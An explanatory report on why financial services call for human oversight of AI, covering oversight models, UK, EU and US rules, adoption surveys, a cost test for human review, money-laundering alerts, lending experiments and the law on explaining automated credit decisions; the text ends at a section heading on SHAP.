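# Why financial services require human oversight of AI

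## What does human oversight of financial AI involve, and who asks for it?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement in which people monitor an AI system, review its outputs, or can correct or stop it. In financial services, AI systems score borrowers, price insurance, flag suspicious payments, answer customers and place orders in markets. Firms and the authorities that supervise them broadly agree that people should keep some control over such systems, but agree less about how much, at what stage, and why.

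### One loan application

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies online for a personal loan of £8,000. She enters her income, her rent and her job. The lender adds her record from a credit bureau and, with her consent, some months of bank transactions. A model trained on past borrowers turns this information into a score, in her case an estimated 6% chance that she will not repay. The lender uses a rule to turn the score into a decision: it approves applicants below 4%, refuses those above 10%, and treats everyone in between as doubtful. It then sends her a letter with the decision and, if it has approved the loan, pays out the money.

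The lender could have a reviewer read every file before the letter goes out. The reviewer sees the application, the score and the system's recommendation, and nothing happens until the reviewer signs. This is human-in-the-loop oversight, in which a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. If the reviewer approves a loan that the system recommended refusing, that decision is called an override.

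In human-on-the-loop oversight, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. For example, a system could send decision letters to applicants while an employee watches its decisions on a screen, including the approval rate, average score and number of complaints. If refusals suddenly double, the employee can halt the system and find out why. Under this arrangement, no human looks at most applicants' files.

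People also oversee the system without handling individual cases. A credit committee chose the 4% and 10% figures. It may also have capped automatic loans at £10,000 and ruled out certain kinds of data, and it may check every quarter how a sample of old decisions turned out. The committee could not have stepped in on the day this woman applied, but it probably influenced her result more than any reviewer did.

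The terms for these positions are not settled. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, uses "human-on-the-loop" for what the employee at the screen does. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the OCC's meaning as "active monitoring with authority and practical ability to intervene". *Humans keeping AI in check* (Prenio and Yong, 2021)SUses the same phrase for human intervention during a system's design and in later reviews, which is closer to the work of the credit committee. A bank that checks its model only once a quarter meets the 2021 definition but not the OCC's, which is stricter and more common-sense.

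The volume of applications strongly affects which position is practical. If the lender receives 2,000 applications a day and a proper reading takes ten minutes, reading them all takes about 333 hours, or more than forty people working full time. If one application in ten is doubtful and reviewers read only those, four or five people are enough. Such a lender would probably combine the arrangements, with clear cases approved or rejected automatically, reviewers handling the doubtful ones, someone monitoring the whole process and a committee setting the limits.

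Oversight is more complicated with an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps and can act through other software. An agent could ask the applicant for a missing payslip, compare it with her bank statements, write the offer and release the £8,000. The lender could require human approval at any of these steps.

### How much of this do firms automate?

The newest British figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave toward customers and markets. 196 firms responded, and DIGIT's technology press article *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of them use AI. The figure was 75% in the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), and 58%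 in 2022. The Bank and the FCA caution against comparing the results directly because the respondents and scope changed between surveys.

The reported level of AI adoption also depends heavily on which firms are surveyed. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey of early 2025 in which only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 81% of 352 financial firms worldwide were adopting AI at some level. Of these 352 firms, 54% were at least piloting it for modelling credit risk, the task in the loan example, and 57% for detecting fraud. In the UK survey, larger firms adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones, which probably explains a good part of the gap between the two adoption figures.

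A firm that uses AI may still have a person take every decision, so adoption alone reveals little about oversight. In the 2026 British survey, 105 firms answered a longer set of questions that covered agents, and 80% of them had deployed some. DIGIT reports how much freedom the firms gave them:

| What the agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support a human decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
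| Act with some autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

A firm could report more than one kind. Sensitive uses were rare. No more than 9% of firms had agents, or expected to have them within a year, for executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) also describes autonomous trading as limited. So an agent that releases the £8,000 on its own is still unusual, at least in Britain.

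These figures cover only agents, so they don't show that people decide most loans. A scoring model with a fixed threshold can refuse an applicant automatically without being an agent. The best figures on automation more broadly are from 2024, and they count uses of AI, not firms. Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* reports that 55% of all use cases involved some automated decision-making, and 24% of those were semi-autonomous. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* explains that a semi-autonomous system makes a range of decisions alone but needs a person for critical or ambiguous ones, which is roughly how the lender above treats its doubtful band. Only 2% of use cases were fully autonomous. The 2026 figure is also 2%, but it is a share of firms, so the match is not evidence that autonomy has stood still.

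In the 2026 results, 94% of the firms that answered the longer questionnaire had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and only around half reported periodic reviews of their systems. Human-on-the-loop oversight consists of monitoring, so a policy without monitoring provides little of it. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% two years before, so a bank's reviewer is often judging a system that another company built.

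Financial firms are among those asking for oversight. In the Cambridge survey, 55% of industry respondents named loss of human oversight as a top risk. Industry, and traditional institutions in particular, worried about it more than regulators did (60% against 42%, in a category that also included "collective forgetting"). This is a little surprising, because regulators are usually described as pressing for supervision and firms as resisting it.

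### Where the reasons came from

Most of the reasons now in circulation were already in regulators' papers by 2021. That August, Prenio and Yong published their review for the Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. They read documents on AI from financial authorities in nine jurisdictions, together with guidance that applied across industries, and interviewed four of the authorities. Most of the documents were discussion papers and statements of principle. Five themes kept coming back, though Prenio and Yong say that the grouping rests on their own judgment:

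- Reliability, or soundness, covers testing a model, measuring its accuracy, updating it and checking the quality of its data.
- Accountability means clear roles inside the firm, with final responsibility at the top. It also has an external side: customers should know that an AI system took part in a decision and have a way to challenge it.
- Transparency has three parts. Somebody must be able to explain how the system reached a result, the firm must document how it built and used the system, and it must tell customers what data it used and to what effect.
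- Fairness means preventing biases that lead to discriminatory outcomes. The authorities seldom defined it further.
- Ethics is broader than fairness and includes other ways of exploiting or harming customers, such as using illegally obtained information.

Besides these five, some of the documents also covered data privacy, dependence on outside suppliers and operational resilience. Resilience included cyber risks such as "data poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from.

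Little of this was new to banks, which had long had to validate and document their models. Prenio and Yong found that existing standards already covered most of the themes. Fairness was the main exception, because international banking standards focused on keeping banks safe and hardly covered how they treated borrowers.

Regulators' attitude to human intervention did change with AI. Under the Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, a bank that uses its own credit ratings must record each human override of a model and track how the overrides perform, since the human may well be wrong. In the papers on AI, by contrast, Prenio and Yong found regulators treating human involvement more as a necessity, to ensure that a model's decisions are not unfair or unethical. The two attitudes are hard to reconcile, because if a reviewer's changes need checking in a traditional credit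 model, it is not obvious why a reviewer should be the safeguard in a machine-learning one.

Prenio and Yong base their case for human oversight on accountability, so it doesn't depend on reviewers being more accurate. People who build models by hand can also be biased and mistaken, they write, but a human can be held "unambiguously accountable". They also note that firms must give up some of the benefit of large-scale automation to get human input. Their review predates the spread of generative AI, which produces text and other content, and of agents. The regulators had in mind models like the one that scored the loan applicant, and later rules had to extend the same reasons to systems that write and act.

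### What the law requires, and what is only guidance

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most detailed legal duty of human oversight. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and places most of its requirements on those it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's guidance page, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as a high-risk example. The full list, in Annex III of the Act, also includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. It does not cover car or home insurance, and it exempts AI that detects financial fraud.

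Article 14 sets out what oversight of a high-risk system means. The provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people in charge must be in a position to do several things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning;
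- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when there is evidence that it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article, 26, obliges the deployer (here the lender) to give the task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

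Under Article 14, a lender could meet the oversight requirement by having an employee monitor its credit model, provided that the employee understands the model and can actually stop it or reverse its decisions. A person does not have to approve each loan. The article requires approval by two people only for certain systems that identify individuals from biometric data.

None of this binds lenders yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. According to Leaseurope, the European federation of leasing company associations, the Commission wanted to tie the start to the completion of technical standards, with 2 December 2027 as the latest possible date for systems like credit scoring. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 and published in the Official Journal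 on 24 July, sets a fixed date instead. The requirements for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They include Article 14, which covers credit scoring and life and health insurance.

The delay came about because most of the Act's official technical standards, which let a firm that follows them presume it complies, do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. According to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by another law firm, Steptoe, the amendment allowed more time but left the Act's core requirements intact. In the meantime,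 European lenders still have to obey data protection law, which already restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those made about a person without meaningful human involvement.

The United States, by contrast, has relied on guidance. On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk management, which covers how a bank tests, documents and monitors the models it relies on. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The loan applicant's 6% is such an estimate. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.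 The guidance is not enforceable, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it.

That left examiners, the officials who inspect banks, with little written guidance on the newest systems. On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for them, *Super Intelligence* (2026). US agencies have called AI "super intelligence", or SI, since an executive order in autumn 2026. The framework has sixteen components under six headings (purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance), and human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls appear under both control and oversight. The OCC prepared the text with the help of SI and says that a human reviewed, edited and approved it, which is an example of human-in-the-loop control.

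This document is even less binding than the April guidance. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it and does not intend anything in it as an enforceable standard. The wording is also cautious. A bank "may" document the circumstances that call for human review, and the level of human involvement "may" depend on the consequences of an error, whether anyone can reverse it, and volume. Still, a bank that knows what its examiner is likely to ask has a reason to prepare an answer. Morrison Foerster tells its clients much the same, and adds that the framework does not change banks' existing legal obligations.

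The OCC also offers examiners an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The tier may depend on the potential consequences, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system, and the degree of human oversight. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same logic, the agent that pays out the £8,000 deserves more attention than the model that worked out the 6%, even if the agent is crude.

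Riskier uses may warrant more direct human oversight, but human oversight may also be one factor in deciding how risky a use is. A bank could then argue that a system belongs in a lower tier because a reviewer signs off its outputs. Whether that is reasonable depends on how many of the system's errors the reviewer catches.

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, took up the subject earlier than most. In November 2018 it published non-statutory principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) in the use of AI and data analytics. Under these principles, as Prenio and Yong describe them, a firm should justify its use of personal attributes as inputs to AI-driven decisions. It should also let customers inquire about those decisions, appeal them and request a review, and it should consider any relevant further information they supply, once verified.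 The loan applicant, for example, could send in a new employment contract and ask the lender to look again. Presumably a person does the review, so human oversight here comes after the decision and at the customer's request, a stage that the European and American texts on oversight stress less. Reviewers would then see only the cases in which a customer complained.

The AI Act is the only one of these AI-specific texts that will legally require lenders to provide for human oversight of credit-scoring models, and it will not do so before December 2027.

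### The five reasons

The reasons people give for human oversight today partly overlap with the themes of the 2021 review. Transparency and fairness have carried over almost unchanged. Data privacy and cyber risk, which were side issues in the review, have become reasons in their own right, and concern about reliability often takes the form of concern about waste. Accountability differs from the other reasons because it concerns who answers for a result, not whether the result is good.

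- Waste: a person who checks the system's outputs can catch false positives, such as an honest payment flagged as fraud, before they cost the firm money, staff time and customers.
- Transparency: a person who has to stand behind a decision must understand the reasons for it, and can then explain them to the customer and the supervisor.
- Data protection: someone whose personal data a system has used to reach an important decision should be able to have a human being consider the case.
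- Discrimination: a reviewer can notice and correct a model that puts a protected group at a disadvantage.
- Cybersecurity: a person who must approve a system's actions, or can interrupt them, limits the damage that an attacker can do by deceiving the system or taking control of it.

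## Does human review reduce waste?

### What counts as waste

A bank wastes money and effort when staff chase false positives or redo work a system did badly, when it lends to people who won't repay or refuses people who would, and when it deploys a system it later has to withdraw. The waste-based argument for human review is that reviewers prevent enough of these losses to cover the cost of the review.

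Regulators seldom use the word "waste" and usually speak of efficiency, cost and error. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, or HKMA (2024), which supervises the city's banks, told them in a circular that AI monitoring of transactions had proved "more effective and efficient" than conventional rules. A South African regulator has come closer to arguing that human review reduces waste. Nolwazi Hlophe, a technology specialist at the Financial Sector Conduct Authority, told a conference that too much automation can cause inefficiency as well as risk, because an unsupervised system may raise false alarms and miss the transactions that matter. Nkhwashu (2025) reported the talk in *AI in finance needs human oversight* but gave no figures.

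Sachan, Almaghrabi and colleagues (2024) worked with a specialist lending firm on *Human-AI Collaboration to Mitigate Decision Noise in Financial Underwriting*. They write that people at such firms increasingly see replacing underwriters with AI for a quick return as a flawed strategy. Part of the problem is that a model trained on underwriters' past decisions inherits any inconsistency in how they treated similar applicants, and the firm may find this out only after it has paid for the system. They therefore want firms to audit past human decisions before spending millions on AI.

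Concern about waste can support either more human review or less, because officials sometimes see the human work itself as wasteful. John Hurley, a US Treasury under secretary, said in September 2025 that banks were spending heavily to report cash transactions by businesses they knew to be legitimate. He called this a "foolish waste" of time, according to Davis Polk's *FinCEN and banking agencies release updated SAR guidance*.

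### When a review pays for itself

Whether a review saves money depends on six quantities:

- p is the chance that the system's output is wrong.
- d is the share of errors that the reviewer catches.
- L is the loss that the firm avoids when the reviewer catches an error.
- c is the cost of one review.
- f is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides.
- M is the cost of one such override, for example the profit lost by refusing a good borrower.

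A review pays when

p·d·L > c + (1−p)·f·M

The left side is the average loss prevented per case. The right side is the cost of the review plus the average damage the reviewer does by overriding correct outputs.

Suppose that a lender's system is wrong in 2% of cases and that a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, saving £5,000 each time. Each review costs £15. The reviewer also overrides 3% of correct outputs, which costs £800 each time. On average, review averts a loss of 0.02 × 0.6 × £5,000, or £60, per case and costs £15 + 0.98 × 0.03 × £800, or £38.52. The lender gains £21.48 per case. If the reviewer catches only 30% of the errors, review averts £30 and the lender loses £8.52 per case. With these figures, the reviewer has to catch about 39% of the errors for the lender to break even.

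Wrong overrides cost £23.52 a case here, more than the £15 review itself, so a firm that counts only salaries would underestimate what its reviewers cost.

The choice of cases for review also matters. Suppose the same lender can pick out a tenth of its applications as doubtful, and the system is wrong on 10% of those. Its overall error rate is still 2%, so it must be wrong on about 1.1% of the rest.

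| Illustrative case | Loss averted | Cost of review and wrong overrides | Result per case reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applications, d = 60% | £60.00 | £38.52 | gain of £21.48 |
| All applications, d = 30% | £30.00 | £38.52 | loss of £8.52 |
| Doubtful tenth only, d = 60% | £300.00 | £36.60 | gain of £263.40 |
| Other nine-tenths, d = 60% | £33.33 | £38.73 | loss of £5.40 |

If the lender reviews only the doubtful tenth of applications, it gains £26.34 for every application it receives, compared with £21.48 if it reviews them all, and does a tenth of the work. The lender in the earlier loan example sends only its doubtful band to reviewers for this reason.

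The test omits some things, such as the harm to customers from delay and the value of what a firm learns from its reviewers' corrections. It also treats p as fixed, but a model's error rate can jump when the economy stops resembling its training data. Firms also rarely know d, which depends on factors such as the reviewer's time, training and information.

### Money-laundering alerts

The best-known waste in financial monitoring is the false money-laundering alert. In a traditional system, fixed rules flag transactions, such as a series of cash deposits just under a reporting threshold. An analyst then reads each alert and closes or escalates it, and the bank may file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the authorities. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) cites industry estimates that more than 95% of alerts are false positives.

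Here the alert is the output, so p is about 95%, and review clearly seems worth its cost. Without it, a bank would report or restrict nineteen honest customers for every real suspect. But analysts save so much only because the rules that generate the alerts are so inaccurate, and a better detector would spare them most of the work. AI triage is meant to do this by scoring accounts or alerts so that fewer false alerts reach analysts.

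HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* contains the most quoted figures. The bank checks about 980 million transactions a month with a system it developed with Google. It reports 60% fewer false positive cases than before and says it finds two to four times as much financial crime. HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) gives the same two figures for an unnamed global bank, and adds that investigations became about 50% faster. That bank's system has the same name as HSBC's, so both papers probably describe the same result. The figures also compare a bank with its own earlier results, and much else may have changed in between.

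Even if these figures are accurate, someone still has to sort through many false alarms. If 95 of every 100 alerts used to be false, a 60% cut in false alerts leaves 38. If the 5 true alerts become 10 to 20, between 66% and 79% of all alerts are still false.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a smaller trial, in which a bank and three full-time analysts spent one month using a system to find money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move funds. The share of alerts that proved right rose from 61% under the old rules to over 89%, while the number of alerts rose from 211 a month to 302. Unfounded alerts therefore fell from roughly 82 a month to 33, but the analysts had about 40% more alerts to read because the system found more real cases. The system also wrote a short account of each alert, which the analysts said made their work easier. One month is too short to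 show whether the improvement will last.

Fewer reviews can also mean missed crime. A model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases, according to *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of research on compliance technology. The hours saved are easy to count, but the harm from the 20% of suspicious cases the model missed stays hidden until they come to light some other way.

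False positives persist partly because suspicious customers are rare. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* reports a test on synthetic data in which one model caught 60% of suspicious accounts and wrongly flagged 15% of innocent ones. Half of its alerts were right because 20% of the accounts were suspicious. If only 1% were suspicious, the same model would correctly flag 0.6% of all accounts and wrongly flag 14.85%. More than 96% of its alerts would then be wrong, close to the industry's 95% false positive rate.

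People also help by training the system. In another of the HKMA's cases, a digital bank built a model to spot suspicious backgrounds in the photographs customers submit when opening an account. Its staff had noticed the same furniture, or a similar moving vehicle, behind supposedly unrelated customers. The model was only 65% to 70% accurate at first, but it improved after people marked the suspicious part of each image. The bank later had 25% fewer transaction alerts, largely because it was turning criminals away before they had an account. In the HKMA's words, it "did not waste precious time and resources" on detecting them later. Labelling those pictures saved work on many future cases, and the test above does not count that saving.

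### Do people improve lending decisions?

In lending, researchers can measure waste in profits and defaults, and two large experiments appear to reach opposite conclusions.

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 suppliers that sell to other businesses on credit. All of them used a credit-scoring company whose AI model recommended how much credit to give each customer. The researchers randomly gave half of the suppliers a "slider", which let them move the recommended credit line up or down to reflect what they knew. The other half saw only the recommendation. Over the next two months, payment defaults fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider.

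Almost all of the improvement came from private companies with no public accounts and no social media presence. For other customers, the slider made no detectable difference, presumably because the model already had most of the useful information. When many suppliers competed for a customer, those with the slider had worse payment results. They may have accepted this knowingly, since their sales orders grew far more than those of suppliers without it.

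Suppliers without the slider could often depart from the recommendation too, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Two months is also a short time for judging credit, and trade credit usually carries no interest, so the result may not apply to bank loans. Costello sat on the scoring company's advisory board.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) examined a large American car lender that launched automated underwriting in 2013 while keeping its human underwriters. The lender randomly assigned about 2 million applications, half to the machine and half to people, which produced about 140,000 loans. Profit on the machine's loans was 10.2% higher, and their default rate was 6.8% lower, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. Their annual interest rates were also about 0.44 percentage points higher.

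Much of the difference arose where underwriters had a reason to be lenient. The lender placed restrictions on risky borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value, and it competed with other lenders for each loan. Human underwriters approved an unusually high number of risky loans just under that limit, at lower interest rates. After three years, the default rate in this range was 8 percentage points lower for the machine's loans than for the human underwriters' loans.

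*Rise of the Machines*, the 2025 journal version of the study, reports that people and the machine performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse than the machine on risky and complex ones, where human judgment might be expected to matter most.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In the car-loan study, people decided half of the cases alone, and nobody reviewed a machine's recommendation. The study therefore measures replacement, not oversight, and does not show how many of the machine's errors a reviewer would have caught. It is still a warning about f, because an underwriter who prices risky loans badly when working alone may also override the machine badly, especially if the employer rewards winning business. The suppliers in Costello and colleagues' experiment improved on their model only where they probably had information about the customer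 that the model lacked.

How a firm asks people to use the AI's recommendation may also matter. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate decisions when encouraged to question the AI than when they simply accepted its advice, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

### A lender that brought its loan officers back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a small-business lender headquartered in Zhejiang, in eastern China. Loan officers made its lending decisions from 2016 to 2020. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI system decided every application with no human involvement, and then the company reintroduced people.

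The company reversed course partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the model could no longer make up for high risk with higher rates. Competition had also grown, and the company wanted to lend to a wider range of small businesses, for which written records were presumably less informative. No scandal or technical failure prompted the change. The deployment was not quite wasted, because the company kept the model, which may have suited the earlier market. One drawback of reversing was that the officers it hired, though experienced, came from other institutions and were not the ones who had worked there before 2021.

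Under the new arrangement, the AI system assesses each application using more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A randomly assigned officer then meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. For each loan, they compared the profit under the officer's terms with an estimate of the profit under the AI's terms.

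| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | CNY 126,947 | CNY 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | CNY 12,109 (estimated) | CNY 13,153 |

The officers' decisions earned CNY 1,044 more per loan on average, or about 9%. Most of the difference came from loan size. The estimate assumes that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms, which nobody can check. The profit figures also leave out the officers' pay, so to pass the cost test, the officers must cost less than CNY 1,044 per approved loan, including the time they spend on applicants they refuse.

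An older study of a different Chinese lender did include loan officers' pay. The officers cost roughly $11 a loan and added just over $35 in profit compared with an algorithm, according to the World Economic Forum's *Should credit checks be automated?* (2014). The algorithm had an advantage in this comparison because the researcher had calibrated it on how the borrowers actually repaid. But current models are much stronger, so the $35 is weak evidence of what an officer would add today.

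Officers' changes made about 43% of the loans in Chen and colleagues' study less valuable, which the average hides. Officers helped when they recorded information the model lacked, such as whether the borrower's family would offer support, or why a lawsuit was less worrying than it looked. This raised profit by roughly 0.2% to 0.5% of the amount lent, depending on the type of information. Conflicts of interest had a larger effect. When the officer came from the borrower's hometown, or had fallen behind colleagues in the number of loans approved, profit dropped by about 0.6% to 1%. Results were also worse when officers were likely to be tired, or asked again for data the AI had already processed.

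In July 2024 the company began including the quality of approved loans in its officers' evaluations. Afterwards, the officers' private information added more value and their conflicts of interest did less harm, but the losses linked to fatigue and distrust of the AI grew. Better incentives may have made the officers try harder without reducing their fatigue.

### When the review is itself the waste

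American banks make the opposing argument most forcefully. John Court of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents banks with more than $100 billion in US assets, told a congressional subcommittee in May 2026 that banks spend too much time on "low-value, highly manual reporting". *Testimony of John Court* (2026) says that banks file tens of millions of reports on cash transactions each year, and that law enforcement never looks at most of them. Court argued that reform could free tens of thousands of employees to look for serious crime, and he supported using AI to reduce false positives.

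Court speaks for firms that would save money, but regulators have accepted part of the argument. In 2000, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. People came to read the suggestion as a duty to review the customer again after each report. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with four banking regulators, corrected that reading. Banks do not have to carry out a separate review, "manual or otherwise", if their ordinary controls are reasonably designed to catch continuing activity. They also do not have to document a decision not to file a report. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), an official at one of the regulators explained that staff need not search by hand when the automated system has flagged nothing.

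Court also complained that banks adopting new monitoring technology must keep running their old systems alongside it, which doubles some of the work. This complaint is harder to judge, because a bank that switches off the old system at once may not discover what the new one misses. The global bank in the HKMA's report had to show several regulators that its AI would detect crime at least as well as the rules it replaced, and comparing the two systems is an obvious way to do that. Court objects to parallel running only where there is no "clear, risk-based justification", which would leave room for a limited trial.

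The case for calling human review wasteful is strongest for repetitive checks in which the reviewer sees only what the system has already processed. Re-reading a customer's file every 90 days with no new alert is one example. Reading every low-scoring alert is probably another, if the bank still samples some of them to see what it is missing. Review was also wasteful for simple, low-risk car loans, where people performed no better than the machine and took longer.

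A risk-based rule would tend to send complex car loans to a person because the stakes are higher, yet people did worst on these loans compared with the machine. A high L does not help if d is low and f is high. A bank that follows the OCC's suggestion that riskier uses may warrant more human oversight can therefore end up reviewing the wrong cases, unless it also measures how its reviewers perform.

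The objection is weaker when a reviewer can obtain information that the model lacks, as the Chinese loan officers did in their half-hour meetings. It is also weaker for the final decision to report a customer for suspected money laundering. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) warns that banks that automate aggressively, without a person validating the alerts, are more likely to be fined. Reviewers also have little need to hurry, since the filing deadline can be as long as 60 days.

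## Does a human reviewer make AI decisions easier to explain?

A review that costs more than it saves may still be worthwhile if it helps a firm explain its decisions. Explainability is the degree to which someone can state the reasons for a system's output in terms that a person can understand and check. The argument that it calls for human review has four steps:

1. Firms owe customers and supervisors reasons for important decisions.
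2. Some models do not supply those reasons in a usable form.
3. A person can supply them.
4. A person must therefore take part in the decision.

The law supports the claim that firms must give reasons for their decisions, at least for credit. There is much weaker support for the claim that a human reviewer can supply those reasons, because a reviewer may agree with a score without knowing what produced it.

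### Who needs the reasons

A customer who is refused credit wants to know whether the lender used wrong data, what she could change, and whether she has grounds to complain. A few clear sentences help her more than a formula would.

The reviewer has to decide whether to trust each recommendation, which requires knowing both what information the model used and what it left out. An explanation that makes a wrong recommendation look reasonable leaves the reviewer worse off than having no explanation.

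A supervisor, such as the OCC or a data protection authority, cares more about how the model performs over thousands of cases than about any single decision. It can ask for test results, documentation and trade secrets that the firm would not show a customer. Someone who built or tested the model can usually answer the supervisor's questions better than someone who reviews individual loans.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, distinguishes local explanations, which concern one case, from global ones, which describe the model in general. The two can differ when, for example, income carries half the weight across all applications but one person's refusal depended on her credit history. A letter that gave her only the overall weights would mislead her. According to Górski, most explanation methods serve developers, who use them to find faults and improve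 their models.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to a statement of reasons, known as an adverse action notice. According to a 2023 circular by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the lender must give specific, principal reasons that accurately describe "the factors actually considered or scored". A 2022 circular had already applied this duty to AI, and the ABA Banking Journal reported that the bureau did not accept the excuse that a lender's technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand".

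CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents that day because it had decided, as a general policy, not to issue guidance. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the bureau did not question what the documents said. The duty comes from the statute and the regulation, which remain in force. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the three changes described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern other matters.

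Liput (2026) reports in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the bureau restated the duty in a new Circular 2026-03 in May 2026. Liput runs a company that sells risk management tools to lenders. The circular's number, month and content so closely match those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03 that Liput may have confused the two.

In the leading European case, a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a phone contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. The information it gave her even suggested that her credit was very good.

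In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in an automated decision about them. A complex formula does not meet that standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because an ordinary person could not understand them. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna had thought the company should give the customer its formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the result. The judges suggested that the company might instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

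Under this ruling, a company cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse for not explaining a decision. It can no longer automatically withhold information as a trade secret either. If it claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Under the American and European rules, which both use the word "actually", a firm must give the reasons that produced the decision, and a sensible reason that someone thought of later does not count.

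Regulators have fined firms that failed to explain automated decisions. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a statement by Hamburg's data protection authority, describes a €492,000 fine against a financial company. The company's system automatically refused credit cards to several customers with good credit, and the company did not adequately explain the refusals when the customers asked. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve its process, and the company accepted it. In an earlier case, Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 over a card refusal, according to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision making*.

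None of these duties requires a person to write the explanation. An automated system that produced accurate and readable reasons could meet them, though data protection law separately gives people a right to human intervention. Adding a reviewer can even weaken the customer's position, because the right in the Dun & Bradstreet case applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender whose reviewers play a real part might not be bound by it. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive closes most of this gap for loans. As Górski explains, it entitles applicants to a clear explanation whenever automated processing is "involved" in assessing their credit. Article 86 of the AI Act also gives a right to an explanation, but only where other EU law does not already provide one, so Górski considers it irrelevant to credit scoring.

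### How SHAP divides a score

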